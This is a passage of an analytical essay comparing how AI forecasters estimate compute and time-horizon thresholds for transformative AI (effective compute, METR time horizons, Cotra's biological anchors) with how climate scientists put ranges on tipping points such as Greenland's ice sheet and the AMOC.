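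Hernandez and Brown could train an old program and a new one to the same standard, but nobody can do this for the best models of 2026. If algorithms have improved 3-fold a year since 2020, matching those models with 2020 algorithms would take over 700 times as much compute as they needed, and might not be possible with any amount. So for the capabilities that forecasters care about most, A is always an extrapolation.

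### What effective compute leaves out

AI models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes compute that isn't counted as training compute. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models do without this written reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT). On 43 sets of test questions, models like GPT-5.5 had about an even chance of correctly answering questions that take a person three minutes. That length has doubled about once a year since 2019. Models that can reason at length now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, and the length of those tasks has doubled every few months. Written reasoning probably explains much of the difference, though perhaps not all of it, because the software tasks are of a different kind.

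Answering compute therefore affects an AI threshold the way deforestation affects the Amazon's. The more answering compute a developer uses, the less training compute a capability may need. A threshold stated only in training compute depends on an assumed amount of answering compute, which forecasters often leave unstated.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem. After training a language model to predict text, developers have it attempt tasks and reward it for succeeding. They can add the FLOP from this stage to the total, but those FLOP don't improve every ability equally. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress didn't clearly accelerate on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without outside tools, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier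 data for comparison. A single value of A can't be right for both mathematics and work that a computer can't check.

Better data and tools can also raise a model's ability without much extra training compute. In the experiment that retrained a small language model on news articles and test questions, changing the share of questions was enough to turn failure into success. A model that can run its own code can find mistakes it would otherwise miss. If a forecaster counted all of these improvements as part of A, then A would cover everything that makes models better other than training compute, and the only way to estimate it would be to measure what the models can do.

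### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures ability directly rather than by compute. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, GPT-4's is about four minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. If t is the time a task takes a person and p is a model's chance of completing it, METR's original method fits the curve

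ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

to the model's successes and failures. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). Asking for more reliability shortens it. With a β of 0.6 (an invented value), a model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a fifth as long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That rate is equivalent to 10-fold growth a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for effective compute. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when models started using more compute to answer. Effective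 compute doesn't include this extra compute, so the two scales aren't interchangeable, and their growth rates can easily diverge again.

According to the full title of METR's November report, capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Another is that the best models now complete most of the older tasks, which leaves few failures to show where their limit lies. METR (2026) warned in March that this made its results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

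Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR tried. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since choosing what to research takes similar judgement, a 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks may be weak evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

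The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, even for software. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. It rose much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30, although both are 10-fold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing from its testers and used an expert's estimate instead.

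*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how much such errors matter. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

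*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that there is a far larger error. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are Naam's reconstruction rather than METR's own measurements, and work inside a company is messier than a test. Still, the gap matters for forecasting when AI will do that work.

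Dividing an error in the time horizon by the growth rate gives the error in the date, as with an error in a compute threshold. The right-hand column assumes horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Source of error | Change in the time horizon | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the statistical model | Up to 20% shorter | About 1 month |
| People's failed attempts | 28–47% longter | 1 to 2 months |
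| Human times all too high or too low | 2.3-fold either way | About 4 months |
| Company work instead of benchmark tasks | 33- to 41-fold shorter | 18 to 19 months |

Even the largest error would delay the forecast date by less than two years if horizons for company work grow as fast as those for benchmark tasks. Naam denies that they do. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is short, but if the slower growth continued, the delay would be much longer than those in the table.

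### How errors in the scale reach the threshold

Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way Celsius does. If equal increases in time horizon meant equal increases in ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it, which is hard to believe.

Uneven steps in the scale are a good reason not to read much into the shape of a capability curve, but they are less of a problem for threshold forecasts. P(M(t) ≥ Θ) is the probability that the level reached is at least as high as the threshold, so stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another doesn't change it, as long as the order stays the same and the threshold moves with everything else. Uneven steps do matter when a forecaster extends a trend, because growth that looks steady over one part of the scale may not continue over the next.

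Revisions to the scale are more serious when they change a model's position relative to the threshold. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks. Most of the new values fell within the old error ranges, but a model close to a threshold could have ended up on the other side of it without changing.

With effective compute, an error in A has the same effect as an error in the threshold. In orders of magnitude, a training run crosses the threshold when

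log C ≥ log Θ − log A.

The right-hand side is the threshold in ordinary FLOP, and its uncertainty comes from both Θ and A. If the two errors are independent, with standard deviations σ_Θ and σ_A, the combined standard deviation is √(σ_Θ² + σ_A²). The threshold in the earlier invented example had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Adding one order of magnitude of uncertainty about A raises that to only 3.2 orders of magnitude.

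A wrong rate of progress does more harm, because the resulting error grows every year. Using Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold a year when the true rate was 3-fold would make A too small by a factor of about 300 after ten years, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. The forecaster would think the capability was much further away than it was. In the climate case, an error of 0.1 °C in measured warming would change the probability that the world has already passed Greenland's threshold by about seven percentage points, and the error wouldn't grow with time.

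Errors in A also affect every compute threshold at once. If forecasters underestimate algorithmic progress, all their dates for reaching thresholds measured in effective compute will be too late. In contrast, glaciologists can be wrong about the warming at which Greenland's ice sheet tips without making the estimate for the Amazon wrong.

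## How climate scientists put ranges on warming thresholds

Climate scientists can't test by experiment how much warming would tip the Greenland ice sheet, so they infer the threshold from models, records of past climates and present-day measurements. The results often differ, so scientists also have to judge how far to trust each source. To set a range, some research groups have interviewed a few specialists at length, some have surveyed a larger number, and some have read the literature and chosen the range themselves. An interview or survey is called an expert elicitation if it follows a formal procedure for drawing out probabilities, with steps to limit known biases.

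### Interviews that start with the extremes

For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues interviewed 12 leading AMOC specialists for five to seven hours each. The researchers had spent two years on a 60-page list of questions, which they tested on a senior climate scientist and sent to the specialists two weeks before the interviews. The specialists could consult papers and model results as they answered.

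People who give probability distributions tend to make their ranges too narrow (overconfidence) and to stay too close to a number they have already named (anchoring). For example, someone who first says that the AMOC will probably weaken by 30% may then put the extremes at 20% and 40% simply because those numbers are near 30.

The interviewers asked for the extreme values first, before the specialist had named a central figure that could act as an anchor. Next they asked the specialist to think of circumstances that might widen the range. This works against overconfidence, because people tend to leave out an outcome until they have thought of a way it could happen. They then asked for points inside the range and left the best estimate until last. Zickfeld and colleagues say that these steps reduce these biases but can't eliminate them.

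For the main question on tipping, 12 specialists were asked how likely an AMOC collapse was to happen, or become irreversible, by 2100 at different amounts of warming since 2000. Three thought a collapse this century was impossible at any warming they considered, and one didn't answer. Of the other eight, four gave a probability of at least 5% at 2 °C. At 4 °C, all eight gave a probability clearly above zero, and three put it at 40% or more. At 6 °C, four gave at least 50%, including two who said 90%.

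Zickfeld and colleagues plotted each expert's answers separately and did not push the group towards a consensus. An average of the answers for 4 °C would hide that some leading specialists saw no risk and others saw a risk close to 50%. The researchers write that "the route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting." They had chosen the 12 experts to cover the main schools of thought, so the number who held a view is weak evidence that it is right.

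Long interviews also reveal the experts' reasons for their estimates. One specialist thought that even a doubling of CO₂ was as likely to lead to collapse as to recovery. Most models showed a recovery, but this specialist thought they poorly represented the sinking of water in the Nordic Seas and the melting of Greenland. Another expected stronger winds to cool the North Atlantic and help keep the circulation going. The experts agreed much more closely on the AMOC's current strength, with median estimates between 14 and 18 million cubic metres per second, while climate models ranged from 10 to 30 million.

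The interviewers checked the answers for 4 °C against a separate question about how strong the AMOC would be in 2100. Nine specialists gave reasonably consistent answers. The other two had given a low probability that the AMOC would have collapsed by then, but a higher probability that it would have collapsed or passed the point of no return. Both answers can be right, since a collapse takes time. But one of the two, when asked to explain, could not readily reconstruct his thinking.

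### How likely, given this much warming?

In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) call face-to-face interviews the gold standard, but they used an interactive computer questionnaire to reach more people. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists took part, and 43 of them gave probabilities. Five of Zickfeld's 12 specialists were in the group, so the two studies are not fully independent.

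The questionnaire defined each event by the state in which it would end:

- **AMOC:** sinking stops permanently in the Labrador Sea, and the flow of deep water over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland falls by at least 80%.
- **Greenland:** the island becomes largely free of ice.
- **West Antarctica:** the ice sheet breaks up and leaves an archipelago.
- **Amazon:** at least half of the present rainforest turns into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland.
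- **El Niño:** the average state of the tropical Pacific shifts towards El Niño conditions.

The experts had to estimate the chance of triggering each event. Definitions this exact keep two experts from giving different numbers simply because they have different events in mind. For the Amazon, the experts also had to assume that people would clear no more than 20% of the forest, so that their answers would be about warming. Even so, Kriegler and colleagues had to change the El Niño definition near the end, and they left out the answer of an expert who had given probabilities only for the old definition.

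Each expert answered for three "corridors" of warming up to 2200: less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C. These figures are relative to 2000, when the world had already warmed by about 0.6 °C, so the middle corridor is roughly 2.6 to 4.6 °C above pre-industrial temperatures.

Asking experts how likely tipping is at a given level of warming indirectly asks where they think the threshold is. If peak warming is known to be m, the probability of crossing the threshold is F(m), so each answer gives one point on the expert's cumulative threshold distribution. Suppose an expert gives 10% for a peak of 2 °C, 40% for 4 °C and 75% for 6 °C (invented figures). She then puts a 30% chance on a threshold between 2 and 4 °C, 35% on one between 4 and 6 °C, and 25% on one that is higher still or doesn't exist. Her probabilities should never fall as warming rises, which is easy for the researchers to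 check, and only one of the experts failed this check.

The condition also keeps the expert's view of emissions out of the answer. If no warming is specified, two oceanographers could both give a 20% chance of an AMOC collapse by 2200 even though their estimates for 4 °C of warming differ by a factor of four. One is sure that the world will warm by 4 °C and thinks the AMOC has a 20% chance of collapsing at that level. The other gives 4 °C only a 25% chance, but thinks a collapse is 80% likely if it happens and impossible otherwise. Oceanographers also have no special knowledge of how much coal people will burn. With the conditional question, they supply F, somebody else supplies the warming, and their answers stay usable when emissions forecasts change.

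The separation wasn't perfect. Each corridor contained many possible temperature paths, so one expert could answer with 2.1 °C in mind and another with 3.9 °C. The corridors also stopped at 2200, and experts had to imagine what came next, which matters for an ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt. One expert thought that in 2200 the world could probably still avoid losing Greenland's ice, however much it had warmed by then. That answer depends partly on what people do after 2200, which is the kind of judgement the condition was meant to exclude.

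The specialists' answers about the AMOC may reflect chance as well as uncertainty about a threshold. Half of the specialists in Zickfeld's study thought that even someone with full knowledge of the climate and the physics could predict the circulation's future only within a broad range.

### Lower and upper probabilities

Kriegler and colleagues thought the evidence was too poor to ask for a single probability, so they asked for a lower and an upper one. Together these form an imprecise probability. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the Greenland ice sheet tips. Someone who puts the chance at exactly 30% would buy the ticket for anything under 30 cents and sell it for anything over 30 cents. Someone less certain might buy only below 10 cents, sell only above 60 cents, and refuse to bet in between. Her lower probability is 0.1 and her upper probability is 0.6. Someone who knows nothing would have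 a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

An imprecise probability describes someone who won't average the values in her interval into a single probability. If the doubtful person instead thought every value from 0.1 to 0.6 equally likely to be right, she could average them to 0.35 and bet using that probability like anyone else.

The questionnaire first asked whether triggering or not triggering was more probable, then which verbal descriptions of likelihood did not fit the expert's view, and finally for cautious lower and upper bounds. The experts also had to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their work. The philosophers Lam and Majszak, in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* (2022), describe this as a way of getting people to widen their intervals. After seeing everyone's anonymous answers, the experts could revise their own.

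Experts could also decline to give probabilities for an event. They did so in 21% of responses, either because they thought probabilities were inappropriate or because they didn't think the event would be dangerous. Nine of the 52 declined for every event. One expert declined the Greenland question, reasoning that even the fastest melt would take 600 years. Letting experts decline keeps out numbers they wouldn't believe in, but it may also bias the results. Some declined the AMOC question because a collapse seemed remote, and they would presumably have given low probabilities.

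The intervals were very wide, with a third of them covering at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Among "core experts", the figure was 38%, so knowing the subject better didn't make people more precise. Participants had rated their own expertise on each event from 1 (active researcher) to 4 (leading expert), and they counted as core experts on the events they rated highest. A scientist who gave a 2 for the Amazon and a 1 for everything else was therefore a core expert on the Amazon. Kriegler and colleagues relaxed the rule for the two ice sheets, since people who study one usually know a good deal about the other.

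Kriegler and colleagues combined the answers by averaging the core experts' lower probabilities and, separately, their upper ones. They saw no good way to tell whose judgement deserved more weight, and scoring experts on past forecasts wasn't practical here. They therefore started with equal weights, then let each weight vary by up to 50%, and then by up to 100%, in both cases choosing the weights that made the interval widest.

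In an invented example, three experts give lower probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, which average 0.4 with equal weights. If each weight can vary by 50%, the lowest possible average is 0.28, and if each can vary by 100%, it is 0.17. At 100%, an expert's weight can be anything from zero to twice an equal share, so the lowest average comes from doubling the weight of the half of the group that gave the lowest probabilities and ignoring the rest.

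The best-known results are for the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. This chance can't be lower than that of the most likely event, and how much higher it is depends on how the events affect one another, which the experts also estimated. The table gives the lower bounds.

| Warming from 2000 to 2200 | Equal weights | Weights varied by up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
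| 2 to 4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Over 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The figures of 0.16 and 0.56 are very cautious lower bounds. They use the low end of each expert's interval and, for each event, only the less worried half of the core experts. Even so, they put the chance of at least one event above 50% if warming exceeds 4 °C. The upper bounds were almost all 1, so they rule nothing out. The 0.16 therefore means "at least 16%", and the best estimate could be far higher. *The odds of tipping* (2009), a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where Kriegler worked, dropped the "at least" and reported "a one in six chance".

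At the highest level of warming, most experts put the lower end of their probability ranges for the loss of Greenland's ice and the dieback of the Amazon at 0.5 or more. Even a very wide range can therefore be useful, as long as its lower end is above zero.

### Ranges from the literature

Armstrong McKay and colleagues based their 2022 ranges on the studies published since 2008, without surveying anyone. They noted what each study implied about a threshold, then used their own judgement to choose a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for each of the 16 tipping elements. They also graded their confidence in each range on the IPCC's scale from very low to very high, based on how robust the evidence is and how well the studies agree.

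| Tipping element | Minimum (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | Maximum (°C) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3 | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | High |
| Tropical coral reefs | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | High |
| Permafrost, abrupt thaw | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | Medium |
| Barents Sea ice | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Low |
| Labrador and Irminger Sea convection | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 | High |
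| Mountain glaciers | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Medium |
| Sahel and West African monsoon | 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | Low |
| East Antarctic subglacial basins | 2 | 3 | 6 | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | Low |
| Permafrost, collapse | 3 | 4 | 6 | Low |
| AMOC | 1.4 | 4 | 8 | Low |
| Boreal forest, southern dieback | 1.4 | 4 | 5 | Low |
| Boreal forest, northern expansion | 1.5 | 4 | 7.2 | Low |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | High |
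| East Antarctic ice sheet | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | Medium |

For Greenland, the tipping event is the loss of most of the ice sheet, which holds enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres. In their supplement, Armstrong McKay and colleagues base the minimum of 0.8 °C mainly on observations. Between 2000 and 2005, when warming was at about that level, the surface of the ice sheet was losing more ice than snowfall replaced, and the central-western part has since shown statistical signs of losing stability.

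The best estimate of 1.5 °C comes from two modelling studies, which put the threshold at about 1.5 and 1.6 °C, and from evidence that the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period in the distant past. One of those studies had an upper limit of 3.2 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues lowered it to 3 °C, partly because the IPCC expects nearly all the ice to disappear, over several thousand years, if warming stays above that level.

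One study, however, put the threshold at 2.7 °C, and a model that simulated the ice and atmosphere together showed no sharp threshold, although some of the loss became irreversible at 2 to 2.5 °C. The range was still given high confidence because two very different kinds of evidence, models and past climates, gave similar threshold temperatures.

The bottom of Greenland's range is a temperature at which the ice sheet began to show signs of instability, and the top is one at which its loss seems nearly certain. Neither came with a probability, so Deutloff and colleagues had to assume that they were the 5th and 95th percentiles.

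The AMOC's maximum of 8 °C comes from a set of climate models combined with a simpler model that allowed for more meltwater from Greenland. In that study, a collapse meant losing 80% of the AMOC's strength, which became likely at about 8 °C. But in most of the models the AMOC weakened gradually, and only one showed a collapse that is hard to reverse. The 8 °C maximum may therefore be less a tipping threshold than the warming at which a steady decline reaches 80%.

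At the low end, the AMOC collapsed at 1.4 to 1.9 °C of warming in three runs of one climate model, and at about 1.5 °C in another model after researchers corrected its bias towards stability. In two further models, it collapsed at close to the best estimate of 4 °C. Because the models agreed so little, Armstrong McKay and colleagues assigned low confidence to the AMOC's range.

The threshold estimate for Barents Sea ice also has low confidence, although its range is the narrowest of all at 1.5 to 1.7 °C. The range comes from only two of the 37 models that researchers searched for abrupt changes. It is narrow because those two models gave similar temperatures, but that agreement doesn't explain why the other 35 showed no such loss, or establish what temperature a third model with the same behaviour would give. Scientists know Greenland's threshold better than this one, although a reader who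 saw only the ranges would think the opposite.

Revisions to earlier estimates are another reason not to trust a narrow range. In 2008, the published range for both the AMOC and the West Antarctic ice sheet was 3.5 to 5.5 °C. By 2022, the AMOC range was more than three times as wide, and the West Antarctic range was 1 to 3 °C, entirely below the old one.

### Objections to relying on judgement

Scientists who worry about tipping points are probably more willing to answer a long questionnaire about them. Kriegler and colleagues accept that this self-selection may have biased their results. They published the participants' names so that readers could judge, and point out that the answers varied too much to have come from a group with a single view. This only partly answers the concern, because a group can disagree widely and still be more worried than its field on average. The caution built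 into the lower bounds probably protects better against this bias. Lam and Majszak also note that the experts came from only nine countries, all in the global North.

Asking about a disaster can also make it seem more likely, since people tend to give higher probabilities to things they can easily imagine. Kriegler and colleagues reply that their experts could express concern through the upper probability while leaving the lower one at zero, meaning that the event might have no chance of happening. The lower probability was zero in 71% of cases for the low-warming corridor, 33% for the middle one and 10% for the high one.

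According to Lam and Majszak, papers on tipping points and their interactions very often draw on one of a handful of expert elicitations. *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2025) lists at least six models that use the Kriegler survey, mostly to estimate how one tipping element affects another. If several models agree because they all contain the same experts' opinions, their agreement isn't evidence that the experts were right.

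Those opinions are also about 20 years old. Lam and Majszak cite a 2021 review that found later research had largely supported and refined them, which is somewhat reassuring. But Armstrong McKay and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a new elicitation was overdue, and three years later Bara and colleagues were still building on the old survey.

The most basic objection to expert elicitation is that expressing an opinion as a number doesn't make it data. Kriegler and colleagues note the common criticism that elicitation adds nothing to science until data or theory confirms it. They reply that governments have to decide before then, and that a careful summary of what specialists believe is more useful to them than no summary. Waiting for a test isn't practical either because, as *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) points out, nobody can establish how reliable an uncertainty estimate for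 a real tipping event is until the event has happened.

Lam and Majszak argue that expert judgement about tipping points is a scientific result in its own right. An expert can combine model runs, past climates and theory in a way that no current model does. In their example, two researchers showed in 2021 that the AMOC in an ocean model could collapse below its usual threshold if fresh water arrived fast enough. The IPCC had called an abrupt collapse before 2100 very unlikely. It weakened this to "medium confidence" that one would not occur, although none of the latest climate models showed such a collapse this century.

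This defence works best when the experts know something that the models leave out. But experts have often learned much of what they know from the models, which they also helped to build and tune. Modellers tend to discard runs that become unstable or change abruptly, so an expert who relies on the remaining runs may underestimate the chance of tipping. Lam and Majszak suggest that theory can help reduce this circularity, and Greenland's range also drew on evidence from past climates.

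Procedures meant to reduce bias can also introduce it. Experts who imagine a critical colleague from the future become more cautious and may understate the chance of tipping. Lam and Majszak therefore describe elicitation as a way to manage the subjective part of a judgement rather than remove it.

Expert judgements are most likely to be mistaken for data when other researchers reuse them. Bara and colleagues turned the 2022 ranges into curves and treated a narrow range as a sign that experts were confident or agreed. By that rule, the threshold for Barents Sea ice, which their model leaves out, would be the most certain of all 16. They also interpreted the lower end of a range differently from Deutloff and colleagues. Their curve for Greenland is at only 0.1% at 0.8 °C, where Deutloff and colleagues assumed 5%. The original range isn't enough to determine which is right.

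### Revisions since 2022

The clearest recent change is to the threshold range for coral reefs. Global Tipping Points, the website of a large international assessment, now gives a central threshold of 1.2 °C and an upper threshold of 1.5 °C, down from a best estimate of 1.5 °C and a maximum of 2 °C in 2022. PIK's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing* notes that warming of 1.3 to 1.4 °C has already passed the new central value. In 2022, estimated warming was about 0.4 °C below the best estimate of the threshold. The lower threshold accounts for roughly half of the change since then, and the higher warming figure accounts for the other half.

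The website also gives a probability for the top of the range, so the next modeller doesn't have to guess one. It gives the reefs a more than 99% chance of tipping if warming settles at 1.5 °C, which is higher than the 95% that Deutloff and colleagues assigned to the maximums from 2022.

The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* lists Greenland's threshold as updated since the 2023 edition and still rates confidence that the ice sheet can tip as high. According to PIK's summary of the report, both Greenland and West Antarctica may reach their tipping points just above 1.5 °C.

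Researchers have also begun a systematic comparison of models, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues had called for alongside a new elicitation. In the Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP), different groups run the same experiments on their own models. The German Climate Computing Centre's project report, *First steps towards the realisation of the Tipping Point Modelling Intercomparison Project*, says that the comparison started in the year to April 2026, with the first set of results from full climate models. In April 2026, many groups presented their first findings, along with some early analyses across several models, according to MPI-GEA's *Tokyo TIPMIP General Assembly and Kyoto CMIP workshop* (2026). Shared experiments should help most with cases like Barents Sea ice, because they show how many models tip under the same warming.

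They can't correct a mistake that all the models share. CMIP (2026), which coordinates the main international climate model comparisons, reported in a June 2026 summary of talks on tipping points that the AMOC recovered more easily in the models than researchers had expected, even after large disturbances. But CMIP warned that the models may be biased towards smooth, reversible changes because they leave out processes such as the interaction between the ocean and moving ice sheets. Ten of the 12 specialists Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed in 2004 had already rated the models' ability to predict changes in ice sheets and glaciers as very poor.

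## How AI forecasters put ranges on compute thresholds

Nobody has yet trained a transformative AI model, so forecasters can't measure how much compute one needs. In 2020, Cotra used the human brain as the nearest available example. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a certain amount of computation, and evolution and childhood produced that intelligence. Later forecasters have relied more on measurements of AI models.

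### The capability and the brain

Earlier forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI soon after a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. Cotra told Filan in an interview that these forecasters had underestimated the cost of finding the right program to run on that computer. For an AI model, that means the cost of training.

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, doubling the economy every two and a half years instead of every 25. To get a threshold, she asked how much compute it would take to train one model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. Several specialised models might together have the same effect sooner, and a lack of suitable training data might delay it even with enough compute.

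Her estimate for the brain comes from a colleague, Joe Carlsmith. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP, which gives a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons may also do complicated computation, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do a thousand times as much as a synapse to change the total.

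Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. An eye, for example, takes fewer resources to make than a camera and has better resolution. On the other hand, the model wouldn't need every ability a person has.

### Six anchors

Cotra built six hypotheses, called biological anchors, about how much training such a model would take. Three of them assume a neural network of the usual kind, scaled up to the size of the brain. They use the formula

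training FLOP = F × H × N,

where F is the computation per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length and N is the number of training examples. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost immediately, while running a company might not give one for years.

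For the long-horizon anchor, F is 10¹⁶. Judging by existing networks, a model that large would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. A scaling law, which is a curve fitted to the results of earlier training runs, puts N at about 1,700 times the number of parameters to the power 0.8, or 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. The central value of H is one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. The product of F, N and H is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra used a distribution for each input rather than a single value and got a median of 10³⁸. Multiplying single values is less accurate for the short-horizon anchor, where it gives about 20 times Cotra's median.

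The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. The argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution took many generations, each months or years long, to produce that ability. But a shorter horizon might be enough, because people can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results without waiting for the results, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasted about 20.

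The other three anchors start from different quantities:

- **Lifetime:** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more experience than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read.
- **Genome:** The model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but still performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and learns over horizons of one to 32 years.
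- **Evolution:** Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each with the brain of a nematode worm and performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
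| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these: more than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra lowered the probability of amounts of compute that already seemed too small. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2019 and didn't transform the economy. Cotra gave thresholds below that level no probability and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, reasoning that some company would have paid for a training run that size if it were likely to produce a transformative model. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

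### Weights and the combined distribution

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she judged it. She gave the genome anchor only 10%, partly because the mouse genome is about as large as ours. If the genome determined the cost of training, a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person would have cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried to build such models, and none had come close.

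The 10% for "none of these" covers the possibility that even evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP wouldn't be enough with 2020 algorithms. Cotra thought someone could defend 25% but not 50%, since AI models had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. When she later calculated dates, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the threshold was that high.

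The combined distribution is a weighted average of the separate ones:

F(m) = w₁F₁(m) + w₂F₂(m) + … + w₆F₆(m).

The weights add up to 90%, so the curve never gets above that. If each anchor follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of two for the genome anchor and three to four for the rest, the chance that 10³¹ FLOP is enough is about 20%. The short-horizon anchor contributes about ten percentage points of that, the medium-horizon anchor five, the lifetime anchor four and the genome anchor one.

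Cotra told Filan that the full distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. It is so wide mainly because the anchors are based on different assumptions about what kind of process training resembles. More precise measurements of the brain would do little to narrow the distribution.

### Brains and scaling laws as evidence

Greenland's range rests mainly on past climates and physical models, and each has a loose counterpart in Cotra's method. The brain is like the warm period in which the ice sheet probably collapsed, because in both cases the event has already happened once. But a brain isn't an earlier state of a neural network, as the collapsed ice sheet was of today's. Forecasters also have to judge which part of the brain's history counts as training. Counting one lifetime gives 10²⁴ FLOP and counting evolution gives 10⁴¹, a difference of 17 orders of magnitude.

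AI forecasters use scaling laws where climate scientists use physical models. A climate model contains equations for how ice melts and flows, but a scaling law describes a pattern in past training runs without explaining it. Cotra also had to extrapolate from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁴ and beyond, while climate modellers have to extrapolate by only a few degrees.

Glaciologists can also watch the ice sheet for signs of instability. Cotra's nearest equivalent was to compare AI models with animals. Her framework implied that the best models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. This is a weak check because nobody knows how to compare a language model's abilities with an animal's.

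When a training run fails to produce a capability, AI forecasters can lower the probability that the threshold is below the size of that run, as Cotra did with AlphaStar. Climate scientists can't do this for Greenland, because the ice sheet could have passed its tipping point years ago and still look much the same.

The weights are harder to defend because one person chose them. Cotra discussed the work with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but wrote that the conclusions were her own.

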